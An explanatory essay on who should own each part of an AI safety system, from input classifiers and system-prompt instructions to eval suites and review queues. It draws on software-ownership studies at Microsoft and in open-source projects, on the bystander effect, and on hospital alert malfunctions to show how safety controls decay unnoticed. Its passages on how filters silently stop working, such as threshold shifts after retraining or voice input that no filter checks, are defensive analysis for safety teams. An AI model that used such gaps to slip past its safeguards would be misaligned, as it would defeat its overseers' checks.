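# Named owners for the parts of an AI safety system, and what happens when a part has none

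## What does it mean to own part of an AI safety system?

An AI safety system is the set of controls a company uses to reduce the harm an AI model can do. Some controls operate while people are using the model, by blocking a message, adding to the model's instructions, or sending a conversation to a human reviewer. Others are applied before release, when the company filters the training data and tests the finished model. All of them need upkeep, because users, languages and methods of attack change. The idea that each control should have an owner comes from software engineering, where researchers have studied who looks after which piece of code. Whether a control needs one named person or a team is enough is hard to settle, partly because people use the word "owner" for several different jobs.

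### The parts, in the order a message meets them

A user's message usually goes first through a guardrail, a control that blocks, changes or flags what goes into a model or comes out of it. One guardrail can have several parts. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) describes a design for small language models that lets through any message matching a list of harmless patterns. It checks every other message against a list of harmful patterns and with a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories (here, attempts to manipulate the main model). If either check flags the message, it is rejected. Because the harmless list takes precedence, one careless entry on it would let every message that matched skip both other checks.

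Many classifiers only produce a score. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a multilingual classifier for incoming messages, sends its scores to the surrounding application, whose developers decide whether to allow the message, block it, log it, ask the user to clarify, or pass it to a person. A consumer chatbot and a research tool can apply different thresholds to the same score. So even for a single input filter, the person who keeps the classifier accurate and the person who sets the threshold may work for different companies.

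The system prompt comes next. It contains the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's words. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding to those instructions mid-conversation, for example when a classifier detects a likely attempt to generate spam or malware. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, the standing safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. The model then answers, or refuses as its training taught it to, and further classifiers may check the answer. The classifiers in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cover both requests and outputs, and a blocked request goes to a less capable model.

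Where a check sits affects how often users get a useful answer. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a set of safety tests in Southeast Asian languages, compared blocking a harmful message before it reaches the model with two alternatives, letting it through with a warning in the system prompt and rewriting harmful output afterwards. Blocking made the responses safer but left more messages without a useful answer. The two alternatives did better overall.

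People back up the automatic controls. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes regular audits of the classifiers and queues of borderline cases for human review. The company can also warn or ban an account, and its staff look for patterns of misuse that no single conversation would reveal.

Two more kinds of control are used before release. Data filters remove material from the training data, often using a list of words, phrases or sources. Eval suites are sets of tests that measure a risk or behaviour in the model. Anthropic runs suites on breaches of its usage policy, on high-risk fields such as biological weapons, and on bias. Like other parts of the system, these suites need upkeep. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its tracking and surveillance suite to keep pace with new threats.

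According to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), labs have converged on layers of this kind because training the model well does not by itself stop attacks. To assign owners, a company has to divide the layers into slices, each narrow enough for one owner. For example, covering 10 kinds of harm in 20 languages makes 200 combinations. Each needs a working classifier and an eval suite to test it, which makes 400 slices. Adding a language creates 20 more slices, and adding a kind of harm creates 40.

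Many of the 400 slices will share software, since a single multilingual classifier may serve all 200 combinations. Each slice is still a separate duty, because a person who can tell whether the self-harm classifier works in Swahili may not be able to do the same for fraud in Thai. If each owner took ten slices, the company would need forty owners, not counting anyone assigned to the system prompt, the filter lists or the review queues.

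### What an owner is

The most useful definitions come from Facebook, where engineers had to track who was responsible for many millions of files, database tables and settings. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) calls each of these an asset and defines its owner as "a set of people who take responsibility for the asset". The set may contain one person or a whole team. If it is empty, the asset is unowned, and companies usually have escalation procedures to prevent that.

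They also define ownership health as whether each asset belongs to the *most suitable* owner. A register can name an owner for every part of the system and ownership health can still be poor, if those people have changed jobs or never understood the part they own. The most suitable owner changes with every reorganisation, and some assets have no good candidate.

The right owner also depends on the purpose. Ahlgren and colleagues point out that one set of people may review changes to an asset while another responds when it breaks. Someone reviewing changes to a classifier has to know how the training examples were produced, to judge whether a change will weaken the classifier in some language. Someone responding to an incident mainly has to be available at any hour and have permission to switch something off. An on-call rota, a group whose members take turns to respond, suits emergencies because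 one identifiable person is always on duty. At Facebook, rotas and individuals were the two most important types of owner. A rota probably suits slow upkeep less well, since a fault that causes no alarm this week can be left for whoever is on duty next week.

Software researchers have not agreed on a definition. Koana, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams*, reviewed 79 papers and found 28 definitions. They separate authorship (who wrote a thing) from ownership (who is responsible for maintaining it). Yet the most common way to model ownership relies on past edits. It gives each developer a weight:

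weight = the developer's contributions to the asset ÷ everybody's contributions to the asset

Someone who made 60 of the 100 changes to a file has a weight of 0.6, and the weights for the file add up to 1. Under dedicated ownership one person has a weight of 1 and everyone else has 0, while under collective ownership every team member has a weight above 0. The measure is easy to compute from a project's history, but it can mislead. A filter list that nobody has touched for three years still has a top contributor in the records, but may have no owner in Facebook's sense. There is also little research on tests, the assets that most resemble eval suites. Of the 79 papers, 33 dealt with the ownership of code and one with the ownership of tests.

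Owning part of an AI safety system can mean doing the work, having the authority to decide, or answering for the result, and separating these clears up much of the confusion. With the Swahili self-harm classifier described earlier, a contractor labels examples and an engineer retrains the classifier. A product manager sets the threshold, weighing harmless messages blocked against dangerous ones missed. If a teenager comes to harm, the head of safety has to explain what happened. Colleagues might call any of these four the owner. *Code Ownership Revisited* (Appelo, 2008) compares one such arrangement to a magazine, where several writers produce the text and only the editor is responsible for the final result.

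An owner in the editor's position does not need to make every change, but does need to know about each one. The owner also needs some authority. Someone who is responsible for a classifier but cannot get its threshold changed or a retraining run funded can do little more than report that it is failing.

### One person, a group or nobody

*Managing code ownership* (Nordberg, 2003) describes four models, ranging from one individual owning an entire system to a team owning all of it together. Nordberg thought no model was best and suggested that many projects should change model as they develop. The programmer Martin Fowler uses a simpler scheme, summarised in InfoQ's *Meeting the Challenge of Collective Code Ownership*. Under strong ownership, only a module's owner may change it, while weak ownership lets others change it too. Under collective ownership, modules have no individual owners. In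 the version that *Collective Code Ownership* (Shore and Warden, 2021) recommends, the whole team is responsible for all of its code.

Collective ownership is easy to confuse with having no owner, because both leave records of many people each making a few changes. *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015), a study at Microsoft that linked weak ownership to faults, uses Nordberg's distinction between the two. Anyone may work anywhere under collective ownership, but duties and schedules are clear. Non-ownership means that several people change the same thing with little communication and little accountability for its quality.

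Their interviews with engineers on Microsoft Office illustrate the difference. Office discouraged strong ownership, and an expert in the area approved changes that others made. The engineers expected many people to edit certain files, and these did not worry them. They were surprised by how many colleagues were working on other files, and wanted to find out why. This suggests a simple test: a safety team could ask its members who looks after a given part, and check whether the answer matches the record of who has been changing it.

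An engineering essay from Meta argues that individual ownership teaches people to care only about their own narrow piece and to defer to the resident expert on everything else. A sole owner also gives a project a truck factor of one, which is programmers' term for the number of people a truck would have to hit before the project was in danger. Appelo warns that collective ownership tends to drift towards non-ownership, as people work on new features without feeling directly responsible for the shared code. He argues that only strong discipline can prevent this, and cites Extreme Programming, which combines collective ownership with constant testing and work in pairs. He relies on analogy and experience and offers no measurements, but the drift he describes seems plausible in a safety team that has a new model to launch every few months and an old classifier that seems to be working.

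Some technology companies use the phrase "directly responsible individual" for a single named person who is accountable for a piece of work, whoever carries it out. The "product owner" in agile software development is a similar role. In the literature that Koana and colleagues reviewed, the product owner is one person, not a team, and is accountable for meeting the business's objectives. A team can still share work, such as maintaining forty classifiers, while one member is accountable for whether it gets done.

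### Why a shared duty may go undone

The best-known explanation comes from social psychology. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms for a discussion over an intercom, and during it played a recording of someone acting out an epileptic seizure. Some students believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four more people were listening. The students could not find out what anyone else was doing.

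Of those who thought they were alone, 85% reported the seizure before the voice was cut off, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other bystander and 31% of those who thought there were four. The researchers called this diffusion of responsibility, and proposed that each bystander bears less of the duty to act, and less of the blame for not acting, when others are present. Each person can also assume that somebody else is already dealing with the problem. Indifference did not explain the results, since many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked afterwards whether the victim was all right.

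A larger group also contains more people who might help, so the victim's chances need a separate calculation. If each of *n* bystanders acts with probability *P*, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With the percentages above, that chance is 85% for one bystander, 86% for two and 84% for five, so the victim was no more likely to get help from five bystanders than from one. Early on, help was less likely with five. After 45 seconds, a lone bystander had helped about half the time, while the calculated chance of help from five was zero.

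The groups were small, with 13, 26 and 13 students. Psych Web's *Bystander Apathy* explains that later research found inaccuracies in the famous story of passive witnesses to the murder that inspired the experiment, but that this did not undermine the experiments.

Evidence closer to the work of a safety team comes from Meta, where engineers often ask a whole team, rather than a particular person, to review a code change. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 12,500 engineers. For half of them, when they asked only a team for a review, the software added one named reviewer, picked at random from the three it rated most suitable. Changes spent 11.6% less time in review. Reviewers did not spend measurably less time on each change, and changes that already had a named reviewer did not slow down. This is good evidence that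 naming someone speeds up a response, but weaker evidence about upkeep, because a review request comes with a colleague waiting for an answer, whereas nobody sends a request when a classifier slowly loses accuracy.

Diffusion of responsibility concerns people who fail to act. A related difficulty arises afterwards, in deciding who was responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson still wanted to keep personal responsibility and to examine closely the excuses people offer.

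One of those excuses, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", fits layered safeguards well. Thompson (2017) points out in *Designing Responsibility* that if it clears one person, it clears everyone in turn. Suppose a dangerous answer in Swahili reaches a user. The eval suite had no Swahili tests, the input classifier missed the request, the threshold on the output classifier was too high, and the review queue was full. Each person involved can truthfully say that another layer should have caught it. Engineers build layers so that no single failure is enough to cause harm, but this also makes it hard to trace the harm to any one person. Knowledge of a defect and the power to fix it may also have belonged to different people.

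Thompson proposes assigning responsibility in advance. An organisation names particular people or groups to monitor its structure and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. He concedes that, ironically, this adds more people who share responsibility, though their duties are more precise. He also wants these overseers to be independent and well informed, but admits that these aims conflict, because the people who know most about how an organisation really works tend to have learned it from friends inside.

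## How can a safety control stop working without anyone noticing?

Many controls break without giving any sign, so their owners may not know to repair them. A filter left unchanged since launch can lose its effect because the messages, software and products around it have changed. Decay is this loss of effect over time, whether the change happens in the control or around it.

The most detailed records of safety controls decaying come from hospitals. Hospital software checks each patient's record against a set of rules and alerts the doctor or nurse when a rule applies, for example when a blood test is overdue. Hospital staff write many of the rules themselves, but the rules depend on drug codes, laboratory codes and other software that different teams maintain. The filters around an AI model have similar dependencies, though they also have to deal with users who try to get past them.

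### Four ways a control decays

People change the words they use, and the harms change too. If Swahili-speaking teenagers start using a new expression for self-harm, a classifier trained on last year's messages may score it as harmless, even though nobody has changed the classifier. Word lists and tests go out of date in the same way.

One medical centre had an alert that reminded doctors to check the blood levels of patients taking carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, once a year. When a new brand of the drug called Equetro came out, staff added it to the list of drugs that doctors could order but not to the alert's rule, so doctors whose patients took Equetro got no reminder. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) report in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* that an analyst found the gap only after noticing a sudden dip in prescriptions of an older brand.

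A control can also fail when something it relies on changes. A company might block any message that a self-harm classifier scores above 0.8. If another team retrains the classifier and the new version scores the same messages at around 0.6, the filter stops blocking them, even if the new classifier is better at telling dangerous messages from harmless ones. A change in data format can also break a control. In another of the hospital cases, the record system switched from storing weights in pounds to kilograms, and rules that used weight stopped working correctly.

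Changes like these are especially hard to track when several companies supply the parts. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that each company can usually see and control only the components it manages. A change in one component may weaken a safety measure in another without the people who maintain that measure hearing of it. They argue this from how such systems are built and do not measure how often it happens.

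A new product may be outside a control's coverage from its first day. If a company adds voice conversations to a chatbot whose filters read only typed text, the filters' figures still look normal because they keep working on typed messages, but nothing checks what people say aloud. A control can also stop working after a reorganisation if it is still set up for the old structure. At Oregon Health and Science University, an alert reminded staff in a blood cancer clinic to record patients' heights, which they needed to calculate chemotherapy doses. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) reports that the alert had not fired since March 2014, because the department it was set up for no longer existed in the software. Departments in that software are mostly units for billing and scheduling, and can disappear with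 almost no visible change in the clinic.

False alarms can make a control ineffective even when it is technically working. If nineteen of every twenty conversations in a review queue are harmless, reviewers will probably start to skim them or ask for a higher threshold for flagging, which lets more of the dangerous messages through.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examines about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time and the rest about 75%. These rates do not prove that staff ignored good advice, since some alerts existed to satisfy regulators and others appeared at the wrong point in the work.

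One of the eleven alerts warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic. It was originally a way for infection control staff to survey patients, and a later change made it interrupt nurses and doctors as well. Nurses at the hospital with most of the overrides thought the task was outside their job, and many of them were new. The clinic's panel of more than thirty experts was unfamiliar with the alert. Al Wahsh and colleagues concluded, among other lessons, that an alert needs an operational owner for as long as it is in use.

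### Why nobody notices

A dashboard for a filter typically shows how many messages it blocks. That number falls to zero if people stop sending harmful messages or if the filter breaks. To tell which happened, the team would need to know how many harmful messages arrived, but it relied on the filter to count them.

A month with no blocks is stronger evidence of a fault when the filter is normally busy. If blocks happen independently, at an average of *m* a month, the chance of a month with none is *e*^(−*m*). For a filter that normally blocks 100 messages a month, a month at zero almost certainly means that something has broken (or that the product has lost its users). But a working filter that averages two blocks a month has about a 14% chance of blocking nothing in a given month, so this would happen roughly once every seven months. If all 400 slices in the earlier example were this quiet,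 about 54 would show zero in any given month with nothing wrong. Filters for rare harms and smaller languages are the most likely to be this quiet.

Partial failures are even harder to notice. A filter that misses one new expression still blocks all the old ones, so the number of blocks each month may hardly change.

User complaints mainly reveal refusals of harmless questions. Failures to stop harmful responses are less likely to be reported, because a user who wanted a dangerous answer has no reason to report receiving it, and a person in distress is unlikely to know that a filter should have activated.

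### The alerts that stopped at a Boston hospital

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital, which had built its own record system. They had access to the source code, the alert logs and the people who had written the rules. They estimated how many alerts were missing by fitting a trend to the periods when each alert was working, allowing for weekends, and comparing it with the number of alerts during the fault.

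The researchers found the first fault by accident. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, often disturbs the thyroid, so the hospital had an alert suggesting a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In February 2013, one of the researchers chose this alert as an example while demonstrating the system. It did not appear, although several of the test patients should have triggered it.

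The fault began in November 2009, when the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099 and nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. Patients who started after the change had the new code, but none of them was due an alert for a year, so the fault had no visible effect during that time. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them. Over the whole period, the alert fired 23,519 times, 29% fewer than the expected 33,293. The hospital fixed the rule the day after the demonstration, more than three years after it broke.

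The researchers then graphed all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. They immediately noticed that an alert suggesting lead tests for two-year-olds, in a state whose law requires regular testing, had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. The alerts for children aged one, three and four had carried on as normal.

Somebody had added two conditions to the rule, apparently by mistake, one about the child's sex and the other about whether the child smoked. Neither had a value filled in, so the system treated both as false and the rule could never apply. The fault lasted 850 days, and Wright and colleagues estimate that it prevented about 177,000 alerts. The number of children affected was probably much lower, since one child's record could trigger the alert several times in a visit. Somebody later removed the two conditions. Staff were supposed to log every edit, but the log had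 no entry for this rule after 2006. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

The other two faults produced too many alerts, and users reported both almost at once. After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders to order mammograms and cholesterol tests. In the other case, an outside drug classification service stopped listing any drugs in the group that includes aspirin. For 19 days the system suggested such drugs for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already taking one.

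The researchers surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software, to see whether other hospitals had similar trouble. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. The most common causes were software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields, with 18 mentions each. When asked how they had found the faults, 24 cited reports from users, 14 cited their own use of the system, 9 cited testing and 6 cited reviews of the alerts' performance. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their procedures would catch every fault before it reached users. The respondents came from a professional mailing list, and people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to respond, so these proportions may not hold for hospitals in general.

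The Boston alerts had an owner, a hospital team whose job was to maintain the rules. The thyroid alert failed because the team's rule was not updated to match a change elsewhere in the system. The researchers were surprised that users often knew about malfunctions when the software developers and the people in charge of patient safety did not. Having an owner helps little if the owner doesn't hear about changes elsewhere in the system or problems that users notice.

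### Later attempts to catch the faults

The Equetro case is one of 68 alert malfunctions that Wright and colleagues gathered from 14 American hospitals and health systems, using 92 interviews, surveys, and records of how often alerts fired and why staff overrode them. Of these faults, 37 had been there since the alert went live and 31 appeared later, so decay explains a little under half. Users reported 37 of the faults, and reviews of firing records revealed 17. In 33 cases the alert fired when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should. Users are much less likely to notice a missing alert, so the true share of faults in which an alert fails to fire is probably higher.

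In another case from the collection, a hospital relied on an outside service to judge whether orders for scans were appropriate. A connection fault kept the results from arriving for four days, so doctors saw no alerts, and nobody complained. An automated monitor caught the fault because the alert had gone from more than 1,000 firings a day to none.

At the Oregon hospital, Kassakian and colleagues reviewed five years of records for 226 alerts. One expert examined a graph of each and picked out 21 suspicious patterns. Four were real malfunctions that neither users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed. Eight had innocent explanations, and the researchers could not classify the other nine, partly because edits to a rule overwrote the earlier version.

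One of the four was the height alert. Another was meant to prompt staff to give patients a flu vaccine before they went home. Each year an analyst switched it off after the flu season and on again before the next. The analyst who normally did this was on leave when two of the seasons began, and nobody else switched it on. The job did have an owner, but the hospital relied on that person's memory, with no reminder or deputy.

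The Oregon researchers also tested control charts, an automatic method that plots how often an alert fires each week or month and sets limits three standard deviations above and below the average. The standard deviation of such counts is roughly the square root of the average, so an alert that averages 100 firings a month has limits of 70 and 130. If an alert averages nine or fewer, the lower limit is zero or below, so the count cannot fall below it even if the alert stops completely. The researchers added tests for longer patterns, such as eight points in a row on the same side of the average. These can detect that a rare alert has stopped, but on a monthly chart eight points take eight months.

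The method could be used on 154 of the 226 alerts, since the others had no stable history to compare with. Where it applied, it flagged 18 of the 19 patterns the expert had found suspicious, along with 44 alerts the expert had considered normal. These results were judged against one expert's opinion, and most of the expert's suspicions did not lead to a confirmed fault. A safety team that had to investigate so many flags might come to treat its monitor the way the Mayo Clinic's nurses treated the isolation alert.

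Counting alerts also cannot reveal one that fires at the usual rate but gives the wrong advice. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) describes eight malfunctions in a single alert, which researchers were testing on patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. The researchers traced the causes mainly through clinicians' comments and by reviewing patients' charts. That work requires someone who knows what the alert is for, which is probably why so many faults came to light in a trial, where researchers had a strong reason to watch one alert closely.

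### How much of the time is a control broken?

A simple model shows why the time taken to notice a fault matters so much. Each slice alternates between working and being broken, and over a long period

share of time broken = mean time broken ÷ (mean time working + mean time broken)

Suppose a slice works for 20 months on average before it fails. If somebody checks it every month, always spots a fault and repairs it at once, a fault lasts half a month on average, because it can begin at any point between two checks. The slice is then broken 2.4% of the time (0.5 ÷ 20.5). If nobody checks it and a fault is discovered only through a public incident, ten months later on average, the slice is broken 33% of the time (10 ÷ 30). Across 400 slices, about 10 would be broken at any moment in the first case and about 133 in the second.

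All of these inputs are invented, and so are those in the other rows below.

| How the fault ends | Mean time broken | Share of time broken | Slices broken, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily automated test, immediate repair | half a day | 0.1% | fewer than 1 |
| Monthly check, immediate repair | 0.5 months | 2.4% | 10 |
| Monthly check that spots a fault half the time | 1.5 months | 7% | 28 |
| Daily automated test, but three months until somebody acts | 3 months | 13% | 52 |
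| Public incident | 10 months | 33% | 133 |

The 20-month figure is the easiest to doubt. In Oregon, Kassakian and colleagues confirmed four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months (one alert-month is one alert in use for one month), or one every 2,075 alert-months. If all nine unclassified patterns were also faults, the rate would be about one every 640. At one every 2,075, only about two of 400 slices would be broken at any moment, even if every fault lasted ten months. Monthly checks would reduce that to about 0.1, still cutting broken time by a factor of about 20, but there would be much less broken time even without checks.

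Safety filters probably fail more often than hospital alerts. People try to get around them, slang changes faster than drug names, and the underlying model may be replaced several times a year. The Oregon count also misses any fault that didn't change how often an alert fired. Any figure for how much faster filters decay would be a guess unless a company recorded its own failures. The ten months may be too short for faults that nobody is looking for, since the two silent faults in Boston lasted about 28 and 39 months.

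Automated tests could detect failures sooner, even without an owner. A script can send a fixed set of harmful messages through the live filter every day and raise an alarm if one gets through. It would quickly catch a changed threshold or a broken connection, even in quiet slices where the number of blocked messages reveals little. It would miss the new Swahili expression until someone who knew it added it to the set. The alarm also has to reach a person who will act on it. In the model, a daily test followed by a three-month wait for repair leaves 52 slices broken, five times as many as a monthly check by someone who fixes what they find.

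## Does software with a clear owner have fewer faults?

At Microsoft, where researchers have studied this most closely, code written mostly by one person tends to have fewer faults than code edited by many people. It is much harder to establish whether having an owner prevents the faults. The studies cover ordinary software, such as Windows, Office and open-source programming tools, so they apply to AI safety filters only by analogy.

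### How researchers measure ownership

*Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) uses two measures, calculated from the record of past changes, that other researchers have widely adopted. The first is the top contributor's share of all changes to a component, which is the largest of the weights described earlier. The second is the number of minor contributors, who each made less than 5% of the changes. Those who made 5% or more are major contributors.

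Suppose seven engineers made 200 changes to the software that runs a self-harm classifier. Amina made 120 of them, Boris 50 and Chen 14, and four colleagues made 4 each. The top contributor's share is 60% (120 ÷ 200). The 5% threshold is ten changes, so Amina, Boris and Chen are major contributors and the other four are minor. If Amina had made only 40 changes and twenty more colleagues had made 4 each, the total would still be 200, but Boris would be the top contributor with 25%, and the number of minor contributors would rise to 24.

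Both measures depend on what researchers count and what threshold they choose. With a threshold of 50%, six of the original seven engineers would be minor contributors. If one of them had pasted in a 5,000-line word list, she might own most of the component by lines of code but 2% by number of changes. *Code Ownership* (2024) compares these two ways of counting and finds that each can miss major developers whom the other identifies. Counts of changes were more strongly associated with software quality.

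### The link in Windows

Bird and colleagues studied Windows Vista and Windows 7, which more than 2,000 developers built from thousands of programs, shared libraries and drivers. For each of these components, they counted the changes each developer made and the failures before release and in the first six months afterwards. They left out failures that the development team did not think worth fixing. They expected occasional contributors to know less about a component and make more mistakes, and a strong main contributor to know the code well and give colleagues somebody to ask.

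The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the number of failures. A value of 1 means that ranking the components by the measure puts them in the same order as ranking them by failures, −1 means the orders are reversed, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

| Measure | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
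| Number of minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Top contributor's share | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Size | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Complexity | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The number of minor contributors correlated with failures more strongly than any other measure Microsoft collected, except after the release of Windows 7. Many Windows 7 components had no reported failures yet when the researchers analyzed the data, which lowered all the correlations in the last column. The top contributor's share had a weaker correlation with failures throughout, and its value of −0.02 is indistinguishable from zero.

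Correlations like these may partly reflect size, because a large component needs more people and has more places for things to go wrong. Bacchelli's lecture slides, *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*, give the counts for two of the components. The first had eight contributors, four of them minor, and the top contributor's share was 49%. The second had 78 contributors, 74 of them minor, and the top contributor's share was 22%. The second component had eight times as many failures before release and twice as many afterwards, but it was also bigger and had changed far more during development.

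Bird and colleagues separated these influences using regression, which estimates how much of the variation in failures a set of measures accounts for together. They found that size was not the whole explanation. In Vista, size, complexity and the amount of change accounted for 26% of the variation in failures before release, and adding the number of minor contributors raised this to 46%. For failures after release, the same addition raised the figure from 29% to 41%. In Windows 7, it raised the figure from 24% to 70% before release, but only from 18% to 21% afterwards.

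The top contributor's share added much less. It raised the figures by at most two percentage points when the researchers added it last, and adding the measures in a different order gave similar results. This matters to the case for named owners because a high top share is closer to having an owner than a low number of minor contributors is. The Windows results are stronger evidence for a link between many occasional editors and more failures than for a link between one main editor and fewer failures.

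### Files with no main contributor

A Windows component can contain hundreds of files, so one with many contributors may consist of files that each have a single author. Greiler and colleagues therefore studied individual files and directories in Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. Most files had only one or two contributors in a release, so they changed the threshold between minor and major contributors to 50%. They measured quality by the number of bugs engineers had fixed.

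Measures of ownership correlated with bugs in all four products. The correlations averaged 0.39 for files and 0.57 for directories, ignoring sign. The researchers called a file weakly owned if nobody had made more than half of its changes. These files had about six times as many bugs on average as files with a main contributor. All the weakly owned files were in 10% of the directories.

The sixfold figure is not adjusted for the files' length or complexity. It also favours files that rarely change, because a file changed only once automatically has a main contributor. Greiler and colleagues checked whether activity explained their results by using only the number of changes to predict which files and directories had bugs. These predictions were far worse than the ones based on ownership. But the precision of the change-based predictions (the share of files flagged as buggy that really were)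 was exactly 0.19 for every product, for both files and directories, which is odd enough to make the comparison less reassuring.

The Office engineers who were interviewed expected some files to have many editors and were surprised by others. They also gave reasons for weak ownership. Sometimes one team was handing code over to another, or a different team was reorganising it. Some files contained features that affected many parts of the product, so several teams had to edit them. Where the engineers expected many editors, they mostly saw no need for change unless poor design was forcing people to work on the same file. They were more open to intervening in the files that had surprised them.

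Greiler and colleagues did not report separate bug rates for intended and unintended weak ownership, so their results do not show whether well-organised collective ownership is as safe as having one main contributor. *Governing the Commons* (Sundelin, Gonzalez-Huerta and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 56 software teams in one American company, which found that collective ownership and shared coding standards helped improve technical quality. But it also cites a study of four open-source projects in which files that several developers had changed became harder to maintain than files with clear owners.

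### Weaker links outside Microsoft

Some of the same researchers found the first sign that the Windows results might not apply everywhere. In *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010) compared Vista with two open-source products, the Eclipse programming tool and the Firefox browser. The link between ownership and software quality was strongest in Vista, weaker in Eclipse and weakest in Firefox. They suggested that in projects run in an open-source style, failures depend more on how many people work on the code than on how they divide it.

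In *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, Foucault, Falleri and Blanc (2014) repeated the Windows study on seven Java projects, four from Apache and three from Eclipse, using bugs found after release. They ran the analysis by file and by package (a group of related files), and counted changes either since the last release or over the project's whole history. The number of minor contributors had a correlation above 0.5 with bugs in at most three of the seven projects, and in none of them when the analysis was by file.

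The choice of period could reverse a result. In Equinox, one of the Eclipse projects, packages whose top contributor made a larger share of the changes had more bugs when the researchers counted changes since the last release (a correlation of 0.60), but fewer when they counted changes over the whole history (−0.49). Foucault and colleagues concluded that no relationship remained among modules of similar size. But in their tables for packages over the whole history, the number of minor contributors still had a statistically significant correlation with bugs, between 0.24 and 0.41, in five of the seven projects after they controlled for size.

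The researchers proposed that open-source projects divide work differently from companies. At a company, nearly all developers work on the product full time for months. In an open-source project, a few "heroes" contribute to every part for a long time, while many others add one feature or fix one bug and then leave. The researchers suspected that quality in such projects depends mainly on how good the heroes are, but they did not test this.

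Greiler and colleagues offered a more technical explanation, that the 5% threshold does not suit small files. Someone who has made one change to a file falls below 5% only if the file has had more than 20 changes, so many files cannot have a minor contributor. Most of the files that Foucault and colleagues analysed by release had no minor contributors and no bugs, so there was little variation in which to find a pattern.

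Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015), in *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects*, tried again with seven new projects in six programming languages, including Rails, jQuery and Jenkins. They identified bug fixes by hand because automatic methods made too many mistakes. This time the link appeared in every project, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.80 between the number of minor contributors and the number of bugs. But the number of minor contributors was almost identical to the total number of developers, because at least half of the developers in each project were only minor contributors. The researchers therefore could not tell whether occasional contributors were a particular problem or whether bugs simply rose with the number of people. After they accounted for size, activity and the number of developers, the top contributor's share added almost nothing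 in five of the seven projects.

Other open-source studies conflict on whether having more developers makes code better or worse. Foucault and colleagues cite a line-level study by Rahman and Devanbu, which found that code involved in bugs was strongly associated with a single developer. This supports the open-source saying that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow. But Greiler and colleagues cite a study of Linux in which files changed by more than nine developers were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability.

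Koana and colleagues found almost the opposite of the Windows pattern at Brightsquid, a Canadian company that provides secure messaging for doctors and dentists. In nine of the company's projects, files with a higher top share had fewer bugs, with an average correlation of −0.63. The number of minor contributors was barely correlated with bugs (0.17). Brightsquid gives each customer request to a developer who knows that customer, so developers often edit files they rarely work on. They may not know those files well, but they do understand the problem.

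The threshold may have mattered here too. When the researchers raised it to 50%, the average correlation increased to 0.47. Two of the nine projects had fewer than ten files. The researchers say in their abstract that there is no strong link between bugs and the number of developers who changed a file, but their table shows an average correlation of 0.69 between the two. Going by the table, Brightsquid resembles the open-source projects, where the number of people mattered at least as much as how they shared the work.

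It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from method and how much from real differences between organisations. Only three of the 79 papers in the review by Koana and colleagues provided both their code and their data.

### Does weak ownership cause the faults?

Difficult code may attract more people. Suppose a company has 50 difficult components with six bugs each and 50 easy ones with one bug each, and ownership has no effect on bugs. If 40 of the difficult components and 10 of the easy ones are weakly owned, the weakly owned components have 5 bugs on average (250 ÷ 50) and the others have 2 (100 ÷ 50). The weakly owned components would then have two and a half times as many bugs, but giving every component an owner would not remove any of them.

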